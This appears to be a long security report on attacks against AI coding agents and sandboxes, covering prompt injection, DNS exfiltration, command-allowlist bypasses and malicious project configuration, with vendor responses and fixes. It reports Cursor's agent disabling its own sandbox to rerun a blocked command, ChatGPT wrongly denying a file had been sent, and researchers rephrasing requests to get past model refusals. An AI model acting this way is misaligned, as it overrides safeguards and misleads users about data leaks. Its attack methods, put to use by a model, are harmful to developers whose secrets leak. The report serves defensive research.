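| VS Code | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Not fixed |
| Codex | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Not fixed |

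The file-reading attack began with a project that looked like a financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up by following the README, and the assistant offered a link to a page in the project. After one click, and with nothing visible to the developer, the page searched the disk and sent out SSH keys, developer tokens and environment files, which often contain passwords.

Claude Desktop and VS Code were supposed to confine a local page to its project folder, but their check covered the page and not the background scripts it started. Codex had no such check. Better resistance to injection might not have prevented the theft in any of the three, because the assistant was following the project's set-up instructions, as the developer had asked. The page's own untrusted code stole the secrets, since it could both reach them and send them out.

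Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, saying the developer had already agreed to trust the project folder. This argument has some merit, since a trusted project can often run code in other ways. But developers don't expect a page in an ordinary browser to read their SSH keys, and the trust prompt gives them little reason to expect it of a page in an embedded browser. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that everyone accepts the prompt because AI tools are unusable with an untrusted project. Anthropic's position was also less firm than its refusal suggests, since it accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed on July 24, the day after Forever filed its own. OpenAI had not replied to Forever's July 27 report when the research was published.

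The Cursor attack did depend on the agent. A web page showed the developer a harmless button and hid a command behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer approved with one keypress. In Forever's test, Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, and the agent then switched the sandbox off and retried, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The command only opened a calculator, but an attacker could have used the same access to run a program that collected and sent secrets.

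Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, notes that its report is also advertising, though the technical details are well documented. Independent tests from early 2026 found a related problem in browsers that an agent can operate for the user. Ordinary browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading another site's data. University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports that in several of the tested browsers, this separation was only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. The researchers stole data across sites in ChatGPT Atlas, and found the conditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. These are general browsers rather than coding tools, but a coding agent that can read a developer's logged-in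 pages creates the same risk.

### When the attacker can use a trusted address

Fetching a schema from an unknown domain is unusual, and an allowlist of network addresses could stop it. An allowlist is much less useful when the attacker can use an address that the agent needs for its work.

For example, an agent working on a GitHub project has to read issues and propose changes, so its user has to let it contact GitHub. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which supplied all three parts of the trifecta by itself. The attacker posts an issue in a public repository. The agent reads the issue, uses the developer's access to open private repositories, and puts what it finds into a pull request. If the pull request is public, the attacker can read the data on GitHub. The attacker needs no server of their own, and the data never goes to an unfamiliar address.

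The allowlist fails because a network address identifies a service, not who will receive the data. GitHub's address is the same for a company's private repository and a public one that strangers can read. Other shared services have the same problem. An attacker can rent storage from the cloud provider the developer's company uses, and data sent to the attacker's account may go to the same address as the company's backups.

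A more precise control would have to check both which repository or storage account receives the data and where the data came from. Checking the destination alone may not be enough for a pull request, because the developer may have asked the agent to propose a change to that public repository, and the only problem may be that the change contains private material. A reviewer who sees the change before it goes out could notice a password in a short edit, but would find it harder to recognise a few private lines among hundreds of new ones.

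Another option is to limit what the agent can read. If its GitHub credentials cover only the public repository, a hostile issue cannot make it read private ones through the MCP server. This works well for fixing a bug in a self-contained public project, but not for adapting code from a private repository for a public one, because the agent then has to read private code, read strangers' comments and publish the result.

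## Data exfiltration through DNS queries

An allowlist of network addresses controls which servers a program may connect to. But to connect to a server by name, a program first looks up its address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup sends a message out of the machine, and that message can include a secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found coding agents that sent such lookups without asking the developer, and sandboxes that allowed lookups while blocking ordinary internet connections.

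### What happens during a lookup

A program that needs the address of docs.example.com passes the name to a resolver, which may run on the same machine or on a central server for a whole company. If the resolver has recently looked up the same name, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise it queries a name server it already knows, which returns either the answer or a referral to another name server. The resolver typically begins with the root servers, which refer it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the servers for example.com. Those servers hold the official records for names under that domain, so the resolver sends them the full name and passes their answer back to the program. *Domain Names* (Mockapetris, 1987) specified this arrangement, and DNS still works in essentially the same way.

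The owner of example.com chooses which servers answer for the domain and can run them personally. The owner can therefore see every new name that anyone looks up under the domain. Even if the owner's server replies that a name does not exist, it has already received the name and can record it.

An attacker can register a domain cheaply and run its name server. If a prompt-injected agent then looks up a name under that domain that begins with a stolen key, the resolver forwards the whole name to the attacker's server. A cache can't answer the query, because a name that contains a secret hasn't been looked up before. The company's own resolver can deliver the data without the developer's machine ever contacting the attacker's server, so a firewall that blocks that connection doesn't prevent the leak.

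### How much data fits in a name

A domain name consists of labels separated by dots. Mockapetris's DNS specification limits each label to 63 characters and the whole name to 255 bytes, including one length byte per label, so a 40-character key fits in a single label.

Many secrets contain characters that are unsafe in a domain name, so an attacker would usually encode them first. Base64, a common encoding, turns every three bytes into four characters. With padding, a 40-byte key becomes 56 characters, which still fit in one label.

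A file too long for one DNS query has to be split across several. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), the security company BeyondTrust describes its own demonstration, in which each query carried at most 60 characters of data. One of the stolen files was a 220-byte list of API keys. Base64 encodes 220 bytes as 296 characters, so the file needs five queries.

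| Data | Characters in base64 | Queries at 60 characters each |
|---|---|---|
| 40-byte key | 56 | 1 |
| 220-byte file | 296 | 5 |
| 1-megabyte file | 1,333,336 | 22,223 |

These counts depend on the attacker's choices. A name can contain several labels, with room for more than 200 characters of data, so the attacker could send the 220-byte file in two queries. Base64 also distinguishes between capital and small letters, but DNS ignores that difference when it compares names. Base32 avoids this problem, but it would turn the same file into 352 characters and need six queries at 60 characters each.

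Many tools for detecting DNS leaks look for high volume, such as a machine that suddenly sends thousands of queries to one domain. That would probably catch someone stealing a database, but a single key fits in one query, and a developer's machine sends many queries in an ordinary hour. To notice the theft, a defender would have to examine the names being queried, for instance by looking for long, random-looking labels under a domain that nobody in the company has used before. Some legitimate services also generate names like that, so this check will sometimes raise false alarms. Even a correct alarm comes after the key has left, but the company can use it to identify which key to revoke, provided someone reads it before the attacker uses the key.

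### Claude Code and CVE-2025-55284

In early 2025, Claude Code could read files inside the project without asking for permission, but it normally needed approval to run shell commands. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, by the security researcher who found the flaw, reports that some shell commands ran without approval, even when an injection had triggered them. The researcher found the allowlist responsible in the program's code and asked Claude which entries an attacker could abuse. Claude identified four network diagnostic commands (ping, host, nslookup and dig), which developers use to check whether a server responds or which address belongs to a name.

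All four diagnostic commands look up whatever name they receive. An injected instruction could therefore make Claude Code read a project's .env file, where developers often keep keys, and then run one of the commands on a name containing a key. Neither step needed approval. The researcher also exfiltrated environment variables this way.

A DNS query can leak data because the agent chooses the name it looks up, and that name is sent to someone else's server. The allowlist appears to have been based on the assumption that commands that only query the network are harmless.

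Claude refused the researcher's first, direct requests for the contents of the .env file, and it refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use to detect leaks. It complied once the researcher disguised which file the request was for and named an ordinary domain. The model seems to have recognised familiar signs of an attack more than the leak itself, much as the agents did in Fu and colleagues' tests. A tester who used one of the well-known testing domains would therefore have seen a refusal and might have wrongly concluded that the product was safe.

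The researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on May 26, 2025, and proposed removing the four commands from the allowlist. Anthropic fixed it on June 6, in version 1.0.4. MITRE's public record, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), followed on August 16 and attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". It notes that a reliable attack required a way to get untrusted content into Claude Code's context. This condition is usually easy to meet because Claude Code reads other people's code.

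The record gives the flaw a high severity score of 7.1 out of 10. The score reflects a high impact on confidentiality but none on the machine's integrity or availability, since the attacker could read data but not alter it. Two days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that listed no exploitation. Most users received the fix through automatic updates, and Anthropic later forced every version before 1.0.24 to update.

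### Amazon Q Developer: read-only commands

The same researcher found nearly the same flaw in Amazon Q Developer's extension for VS Code, which had more than a million downloads. By default, the extension could read files without confirmation and run some shell commands without it. According to Embrace The Red, its code classified shell commands as read-only, state-changing or destructive. Read-only commands ran without confirmation, and they included ping and dig.

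Claude Code had a list of commands considered safe. Amazon Q's scheme was more systematic but failed on the same kind of command, because all three of its classes describe what a command does to the developer's machine. It accurately labeled ping "read-only", since ping changes no files. But it had no class for commands that disclose information, so it treated viewing a local folder the same as sending a message to an outside server.

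In the demonstration, the injection was in a comment at the top of a small program. The developer only had to ask Amazon Q to explain the file for it to send the first line of the project's .env file out in a DNS query. Like Claude Code, Amazon Q refused domains associated with security testing but accepted an ordinary one. The researcher suspected that Amazon was using Claude models, which would explain the similarity.

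The researcher reported the leak on July 5, 2025, and again proposed requiring approval for the lookup commands. Amazon confirmed and fixed the leak but published no advisory or CVE. The researcher could not determine which version contained the fix.

### AWS AgentCore: a sandbox with working lookups

Claude Code and Amazon Q failed to ask the developer for approval. A sandbox is meant to contain an agent without relying on such approval, but several sandboxes also failed to block exfiltration through DNS.

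AgentCore is a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building AI agents. Its Code Interpreter runs code for an agent inside a small virtual machine. AWS originally described Sandbox mode, one of the network modes customers can choose, as offering "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust found that code in this mode could still look up any public domain name. In its first test, Sandbox mode blocked an attempt to contact an outside server, but the DNS lookup that preceded the attempt reached a server the researchers were monitoring.

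To exploit this, an attacker would first have to get their own code to run in the interpreter. BeyondTrust did so by planting instructions in a spreadsheet, which influenced the code the agent wrote to analyse it. The company then showed that commands could arrive in the answers to DNS lookups and results could leave in the queries. This gave the researchers an interactive session on a machine that supposedly had no network access.

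Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, found the same gap independently, and its report reached AWS while the first one was still open.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the leak to AWS |
| September 4, 2025 | AWS reproduces it |
| November 1, 2025 | AWS deploys a fix |
| November 17, 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 files its own report |
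| December 23, 2025 | AWS decides to change the documentation instead of the product |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| April 7, 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| April 15, 2026 | AWS closes the channel |

AWS attributed the withdrawal of its first fix to "other factors" and did not elaborate. It said publicly that the service was operating as expected and that Sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups so that code could reach S3, Amazon's storage service. Customers had asked for S3 access, and a program normally has to look up S3's address to reach it. But this doesn't justify allowing lookups of every domain name on the internet when Amazon's own would be enough.

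AWS seems to have reached the same view. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports that in an April 26 test, Sandbox mode resolved Amazon's domain names but not outside ones, and allowed connections only to S3. Gebala thought AWS had made the change before Unit 42's article appeared on April 7, and wondered whether Unit 42 had described the unrestricted Public mode instead. BeyondTrust's dated record makes that unlikely, because it shows that AWS reproduced the leak and rated its severity 7.5.

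AWS later replaced the documentation's promise of complete isolation with "limited external network access" and a note that the interpreter could perform DNS lookups. During the several months that this description was up, it was accurate, but the product still leaked data. Customers who had chosen Sandbox mode because of the original promise would have had to reread the page to learn that their data was less secure than they thought. AWS's *Resource management* now mentions access to S3 for data operations but not DNS.

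How much an attacker could steal depended on the interpreter's permissions. BeyondTrust notes that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all of an account's S3 storage and every secret in its secrets manager. Unit 42 adds that people attach powerful roles to a sandbox because they trust it, and would not give the same roles to an interpreter with open internet access. Wrongly telling customers that a sandbox is isolated can therefore leave them worse off than warning them that it isn't.

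### ChatGPT's code runtime and similar gaps

ChatGPT can also run code, in a container that OpenAI had designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 30, 2026) reports that the container blocked connections but still performed DNS lookups. Text from the conversation and from uploaded files could leave through those lookups.

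The attacker's instructions could reach ChatGPT in two ways. A user might copy a prompt from a website that promised better results, after which each new message in that conversation could leak. Or the attacker could publish a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions. Check Point demonstrated the second route with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described their symptoms, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the medical assessment.

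When a custom GPT sends data to an outside service through the official mechanism, ChatGPT shows the user what it will send and where, and asks for approval. It showed no such prompt for the DNS leak. According to Check Point, the model assumed the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the DNS lookups as a data transfer. When the user asked whether the uploaded file had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. Asking an agent what it has done is a poor way to check for a leak if the agent is wrong about what its environment allows.

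The doctor demonstration also suggests that DNS, despite being a narrow channel, can leak more than passwords. Sending a long medical report would take many queries, but the model had already reduced the report to a diagnosis, so the attacker could ask for that alone. Similarly, if a coding agent summarised a company's unreleased product plans in a few sentences, an attacker could ask for just the summary.

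The process went much more smoothly at OpenAI than at AWS. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, more than a month before publication.

Anthropic closed a similar gap, but a later deployment reopened it. According to Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox*, the environment where Claude runs code for chat users blocked web traffic but performed DNS lookups before its network filter could intervene. Zenity reported this on November 28, 2025, and confirmed on December 12 that the channel was closed. When the researcher repeated the test months later, it worked again. Zenity filed a second report on May 29, 2026, which Anthropic closed as a duplicate because another researcher had already reported the same channel. Anthropic could have caught the regression by running the original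 test after each deployment.

Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating agents and other untrusted programs, applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to DNS lookups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). Docker rated the flaw medium severity (5.7) and fixed it in version 0.33.0.

These products came from different companies, so carelessness by one team is an unlikely explanation. People who write network policies tend to think about connections, and name lookup usually has to work before software can open one. Turning off name lookup in a sandbox breaks many ordinary programs, often with confusing errors, so people are tempted to leave it on.

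### Mozilla's demonstration: instructions that arrive through DNS

Attackers can also use DNS to deliver commands. On June 25, 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, published a demonstration of an attack on Claude Code. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a repository that looked like an ordinary Python project and did not contain the command that compromised the machine.

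The developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installed the required packages, tried to use the software and got an error message stating that the project needed a set-up step first. It ran that step. The set-up script requested a text record from the attacker's domain, supposedly to fetch a configuration value, and ran the text it received as code. This opened a remote session under the developer's own account, with access to every key in the environment. The developer saw two lines reporting that set-up had started and finished.

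Reading the repository was not enough to learn what its set-up would do, because the command was stored in a DNS record. The attacker could change it at any time by editing the record, without touching the project's files or leaving anything in its history. Hall and Engelbrecht point out that each safeguard covered only one part of the attack, which looked harmless by itself. A scanner found a lookup in a script, network monitoring recorded a machine resolving a name, and the agent read a documented fix for an error.

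A careful reviewer or a scanner with a suitable rule could have flagged the attack, so Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they write that no scanner would ever catch it. The final command wasn't in the repository, but the script that ran whatever the lookup returned was, and running unseen text from the internet is a well-known warning sign. The main difficulty is that people ask an agent to set up a project so that they don't have to read its scripts.

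This case also depends less on the model than the others do. Claude Code never received the attacker's command, so it could not refuse it, and a developer who followed the same instructions by hand would have run the same script. eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) concludes that the security boundary has to move from reviewing code to controlling what the code can do while it runs.

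Hall and Engelbrecht propose that agents show developers what a set-up command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. Showing the scripts is feasible, but downloads are much harder to show because their content isn't on the machine until the script is running, and it may change between runs.

### Approval prompts, filtering resolvers and proxies

The easiest remedy is to require approval for lookup commands, as the person who found the Claude Code and Amazon Q leaks proposed to both companies. It is worth doing because developers don't run ping often enough for the extra prompts to bother them.

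Approval does not close the channel, however, because almost any program that uses the network performs lookups, so an attacker doesn't need a dedicated lookup command. The Code Interpreter leaks in AgentCore, for instance, worked from ordinary code. A developer who approves a test suite or a package installation also approves every lookup it makes. Even when an approval prompt does appear, the developer has to recognise that a meaningless string in a server's name is an encoded key. Approval is more useful for stopping the simplest attacks than as a security boundary.

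A filtering resolver resolves only domains on an allowlist. For any other domain, it returns "no such name" without forwarding the query, so the attacker's server never receives the name, whichever program sent the query.

Gebala's tests directly support this remedy. AWS had advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use AgentCore's VPC mode, which runs the interpreter in a private network controlled by the customer. Gebala set up such a network with no route to the internet and found that the interpreter could still look up outside names, because Amazon's built-in resolver forwarded the queries. Gebala then added a DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's domains and ran the same code again. Outside lookups failed, and Amazon's services still worked. Gebala did not run a hostile name server to confirm that data could leave the network before the firewall was added, but the other AgentCore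 findings leave little doubt that it could.

AWS had also mentioned that VPC customers could add the DNS firewall. Anyone who switched to VPC mode without adding it would have moved from a mode that AWS later fixed to one that still leaked data through DNS queries.

A filtering resolver covers only the queries that pass through it. In the 0DIN demonstration, the set-up script sent its query to a public resolver instead of the machine's usual one. A company's filter would have missed the query unless the network also blocked DNS traffic to other resolvers. Programs can also connect without using DNS. AWS's *Network architecture*, which documents a sample set-up for coding agents, states that its DNS firewall does not stop connections made directly to an IP address. A network therefore needs both a DNS filter and a block on connections.

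The allowlist is also easier to write for some machines than for others. A cloud job that only reads from one storage service needs a handful of names, but a developer's laptop needs names for documentation, package registries, chat and hundreds of other things. A list short enough to be safe would make the laptop unusable. Filtering only the agent's lookups is more realistic, but the agent then needs its own network environment.

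A sandbox can block DNS exfiltration by leaving name resolution to a proxy outside it. Shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy on the same machine, and on Linux they run in a separate network namespace with no outside connection. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks each requested name against the allowed domains and resolves it only if it passes. A name that fails the check is never looked up in DNS, so the attacker's server receives no query. Diagnostic tools such as ping cannot reach the network at all, so the 2025 leak would fail in this sandbox even if the tools it used were still on the command allowlist.

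The check has to come before the lookup. Claude's chat environment also had a filter for outgoing traffic when Zenity tested it. The filter correctly refused the web request, but only after the environment had looked up the name. Adding a proxy is not enough if programs in the sandbox can still reach a resolver by another route.

With this design, programs that ignore the proxy settings, including plain ssh and most database tools, cannot connect even to servers the developer has allowed. A developer tired of these failures may let those programs run outside the sandbox, where their lookups follow the normal route. The protection also covers only shell commands, and Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Still, the design is the strongest remedy available for a developer's machine, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a suspicious command or name.

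Background services other than name lookup can also carry data out of a sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported that agents could use certificate checks to send data past the network filter of Vercel Sandbox.

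## Remote code execution on the developer's machine

Remote code execution means that an attacker can remotely run commands of their choice on the victim's machine. Coding agents routinely run commands, so a running command is not in itself a sign of trouble. An agent is vulnerable when its checks let through a command that an attacker chose, usually without the approval prompt the developer expected.

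An attacker who can run code on the developer's machine no longer needs the model. Stealing data through web requests and DNS lookups depended on an agent that might refuse or stop halfway. A program running under the developer's account can read the same keys, open its own connections and restart itself after a reboot.

Researchers have mostly used three routes, each of which breaks a different assumption in the agent's program.

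| Assumption | How it fails | Must the attacker mislead the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A command with a harmless name does harmless things | Its options can start other programs | Yes |
| The safety check and the shell read a command the same way | The shell runs something the check did not notice | Yes |
| A project's configuration files only describe the project | The agent's program runs commands listed in them | No |

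### Commands judged by their names

In July 2025, Embrace The Red found that Amazon Q Developer classed `find`, the standard command for searching a folder, as read-only and so ran it without confirmation, as it did `ping`. Searching changes nothing, but `find` is more dangerous than `ping` because it has options that start another program for the files it locates, and that program can do anything the developer could.

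Amazon's label for ping was accurate, but its label for find was wrong. The find command can make changes, depending on its options, and Amazon Q checked only the command's name.

In the demonstration, the injection was in a comment in a source file. When the developer asked Amazon Q to explain the file, a calculator opened on the machine, which is a customary, harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code. The researcher then tried to make the agent download and run further instructions from a web server. The Claude model behind Amazon Q often refused to fetch files from outside servers and recognised several disguised versions of the request, but the researcher eventually got around the refusals and connected the machine to a remote-control server. The refusals only protected against this later stage, so an attacker could still have deleted files or read keys using programs that were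 already installed.

The researcher suggested that Amazon require approval either for every use of find or for the options that can start programs or delete files. Amazon appears to have chosen the broader fix and moved find to the state-changing class. Developers now see an approval prompt even for ordinary file searches, but the program doesn't have to recognise every dangerous option. The AWS security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) lists grep and echo among the commands that have needed confirmation since the same update, and adds that invisible characters could sometimes obscure such commands.

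GitHub made a similar mistake in Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes a flaw in the version that GitHub released for general use in February 2026. The built-in list of read-only commands included a utility that can start other programs. Copilot CLI approved the utility automatically, and any program the utility started ran too.

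Copilot CLI also had a separate control that asked the user before a command contacted an outside web address. It looked for known download commands in the text but missed one passed to the utility as an argument, so a single misreading defeated both controls. In PromptArmor's test, the user had just downloaded an open-source project and asked for help with it. An injection in the README then led Copilot to download and run a program without asking the user for approval. The technique worked only on macOS, though PromptArmor says it found other flaws that affect Windows or any operating system.

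### Commands the check and the shell read differently

Even a check that examines the whole command can fail, because a shell doesn't run a line exactly as written. It first replaces variables with their values and expands other shorthand, and some of these expansions can run commands. A safety check has to reproduce this process accurately to predict what a line will do.

GitHub (2026) disclosed in March that attackers could bypass the command check in Copilot CLI. The check parsed each command and classed it as read-only or able to write. Read-only commands ran automatically, while the others needed the user's approval. Some forms of shell expansion could hide a second command in the arguments of a harmless one, such as a command that prints text. The check classed the whole command as read-only, so the shell ran the hidden command without approval. To exploit this, an attacker had to influence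 the command the agent requested, for example through prompt injection.

GitHub gave the flaw, CVE-2026-29783, a high severity score of 7.5, according to *CVE-2026-29783 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

GitHub fixed it in version 0.0.423 with three changes. The check now recognises the dangerous forms and no longer treats commands that contain them as read-only. The tool that runs commands now refuses these, even if the user has turned on automatic approval for everything. GitHub also instructed the model not to run them. The refusal probably gives the most protection. Programs rarely overrule a user who has approved everything, but ordinary development work seldom needs these forms, so refusing them causes little disruption. The instruction to the model is the weakest of the three changes, because the attack begins with a model that is already following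 someone else's instructions.

A blocklist can only catch the dangerous forms of commands that its authors know about, and shells have accumulated features for decades. According to Aviatrix, the security company Adversa AI found in June 2026 that long-known shell tricks could bypass the blocklists in ten of eleven popular open-source coding agents.

One way to avoid the mismatch is to start the requested program directly, without a shell, so that nothing reinterprets the text after the check. But developers and agents constantly use the shell to pass one program's output to another or to run several commands in order, and an agent without those features would be noticeably worse at its job. The other option is to require approval for any command the check can't fully parse. This is safer than a blocklist but produces more approval prompts, and developers who see too many stop reading them.

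### Configuration that runs when a project opens

Claude Code reads a settings file from the project folder so that everyone on a team gets the same set-up, and anyone who can change the project can change that file. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from Check Point Research, examines what such a file could do and reports three flaws.

The researchers began with hooks, which a project's settings can use to run commands at the start of a session. When they opened their test project, a dialog warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code asked before running shell commands during ordinary work, so they expected it to ask before running the hook's command too. Instead, the command ran as soon as they clicked to proceed. Anthropic fixed this by making the warning more explicit.

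They then tested MCP servers. Starting an MCP server on the developer's machine means running a command, and a project can include a file that lists servers and their commands. Anthropic's improved dialog mentioned this, but Claude Code also had settings that approved a project's servers automatically, so that teams didn't have to approve the same tools on every machine. A project could include those settings too, so an attacker could put both the servers and their approval in a repository. In the test, the command ran while the trust dialog was still waiting for an answer. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no server starts before the user approves it, whatever the project's settings.

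The last flaw let a project change the address Claude Code contacts to reach the model from Anthropic's to an attacker's. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust dialog, and each included the user's API key, the credential used to identify and bill the account. Starting Claude Code in the project's folder was therefore enough to give the attacker the key.

This was credential theft rather than code execution, since no attacker's command ran on the machine. But a stolen key could also expose colleagues' files, because Anthropic lets several keys share a storage area called a workspace. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that any one of those keys could read, add and delete files there, including files uploaded by colleagues. The service did not allow direct downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by having Claude make a copy. Anthropic fixed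 the leak by delaying all requests until the user has accepted the dialog.

| Claude Code flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran without their own approval | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | August 29, 2025 |
| MCP servers started before the user answered | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | October 3, 2025 (CVE-2025-59536) |
| The API key went to an address set by the project | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | January 21, 2026 (CVE-2026-21852) |

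The fixes for the MCP servers and the API key work even if the developer never reads the dialog, because they prevent anything from happening until the developer answers it. The fix for hooks helps only if the developer reads the warning and acts on it.

More than six months after Anthropic published the MCP flaw, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a similar one in Amazon Q. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, Amazon Q read a list of MCP servers from the project folder and started them when the developer activated the assistant. The servers inherited the developer's whole environment, which often includes live credentials if the developer works with cloud services. In Wiz's test, opening a project was enough to send details of the developer's active AWS session to a server that stood in for an attacker's.

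The flaw, CVE-2026-12957, has a severity score of 8.5. According to The Hacker News (2026), it affected Amazon Q's plugins for four code editors because they share the vulnerable component, and CISA listed no known exploitation. Wiz reported the flaw on April 20, 2026, and Amazon fixed it on May 12. Amazon Q now shows developers each untrusted server's command and lets them reject it.

Wiz also recommends giving such servers only the parts of the environment they need. If a developer approved a malicious server by mistake, it could still run commands, but it would not receive the cloud credentials automatically.

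Configuration can also run commands through a tool the agent uses. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) published another Copilot CLI advisory, CVE-2026-45033, about a second git repository hidden inside a project. Git, the program that tracks changes to code, can start a program named in a repository's settings. An agent that used git in the hidden repository's folder could therefore run an attacker's command.

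Criminals already use configuration files in this way. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that malware from the Shai-Hulud family, which spreads from one code repository to another, has added session-start hooks to Claude Code's settings and automatic tasks to VS Code's. The malicious code then runs whenever the developer starts a session or opens the folder. Removing the infected package may not stop the code from running, because the hook is stored elsewhere.

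Trent also describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over an active session with a coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious package. Once installed, the package stole access tokens and source code, and the attacker then released a Shai-Hulud worm that spread across about 100 internal repositories. The attacker only had to control what the assistant recommended, not exploit an exotic flaw in the model.

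### Plugin4Shell: a reviewed version that nobody verified

Plugins for coding agents run with the agent's permissions. An author can publish a harmless plugin and later replace it with malware, so marketplaces usually pin each plugin to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code. A reviewer checks that version, and the agent is supposed to install only that one.

On September 17, 2026, the security company Air Security published a way around this protection that worked on four of the most widely used coding agents. *Plugin4Shell* reports that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked which version they received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit ambiguities in how git interprets names to make the agent fetch different code. The agent then installed the attacker's code and reported that it had installed the reviewed version.

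Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a plugin that had been harmless for months could become malicious without the developer doing anything. The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, which excludes most strangers but not the plugin's own author. AIR's earlier research also describes the hijacking of 925 skills, another kind of add-on, through takeovers of their repositories.

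The remedy is a single extra check, in which the agent compares the fetched code with the pinned version and stops if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports the status of the four products.

| Agent | Status on September 21, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Not fixed |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product |

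A marketplace can't do this check for the agent, because the agent fetches the code itself. According to AIR, a marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting only plugins from hosting services that forbid the misleading names, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users, whose agent failed in a slightly different way. AIR sells its own marketplace and says its customers were not affected, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as severe. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products in response, which supports AIR's main finding.

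### Whether configuration attacks are prompt injection

A hook set to run at the start of a session runs before the model has followed planted instructions or made any other decision. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that hooks exist so that an action doesn't depend on the model choosing it. An MCP server that starts with the project doesn't depend on the model's decisions either, and neither does Plugin4Shell, which AIR describes as an attack on the distribution of add-ons, not the model.

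These are conventional software vulnerabilities, and some are older than coding agents. Wiz's list of related findings includes a 2020 flaw in VS Code and a 2021 flaw in an extension for the package manager npm. The makers of code editors already knew that a project's settings could run commands, and VS Code introduced its workspace trust feature to deal with this. The makers of coding agents then repeated the mistake with new kinds of project settings.

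Configuration attacks are still worth studying together with prompt injection because the attacker often has the same access in both cases, namely the ability to put a file in a repository that a developer will open. A developer whose keys were stolen may not be able to tell whether the model followed instructions in a README or the program applied a settings file. Attackers can also combine the two. In CVE-2026-30615, a Windsurf flaw mentioned by The Hacker News, content from an attacker rewrote the agent's local configuration to register a malicious server.

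Better training can make a model less likely to request an attacker's command, which would have helped against the Amazon Q and Copilot CLI flaws that depended on misleading the model. It does not stop a malicious hook, because a hook runs without the model requesting it. A test that measures only how often prompt injections succeed could give an agent a perfect score even if opening a malicious project in it compromised the machine.

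The Amazon Q and Copilot CLI command flaws required the model to request the attacker's command and the program to run it without asking the user. Vendors fixed the programs with fairly small changes to ordinary code, and these fixes work however persuasive the injection is. The model remained as easy to mislead, as it did when vendors closed the outbound channels.

### What a developer accepts by trusting a project

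Vendors and researchers disagree about which of these cases count as vulnerabilities. Vendors often argue that a developer who trusts a malicious project has accepted the risk. Anthropic and Microsoft gave this reason when they declined Forever Security's reports about embedded browsers.

Building a project, running its tests or installing its packages often runs code its authors wrote, with or without an agent, so blocking one hook won't protect a developer who intends to do any of these things with a malicious project. A trust dialog appears at a sensible point, before the work begins, and prompting again for every script would soon teach people to click without reading.

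Researchers reply that the dialogs did not tell developers what they were accepting. Copilot CLI's folder warning, which PromptArmor quotes, supports them: "With your permission, Copilot may execute code or bash commands in this folder." The original Claude Code dialog also used the phrase "with your permission". A developer who accepts such a warning can reasonably expect to be asked again before a command runs, so the vendor can hardly cite that acceptance as consent to commands that run without asking.

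PromptArmor reported its findings to GitHub on February 25, 2026. GitHub confirmed them the next day but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and said it might make the check stricter later. Eight days after that reply, GitHub published another flaw, CVE-2026-29783, and rated it high severity. Both flaws let an injection run commands that should have needed approval. PromptArmor's technique worked only on macOS, which might explain some of the difference in treatment, but it would still have exposed every developer who used Copilot CLI on a Mac.

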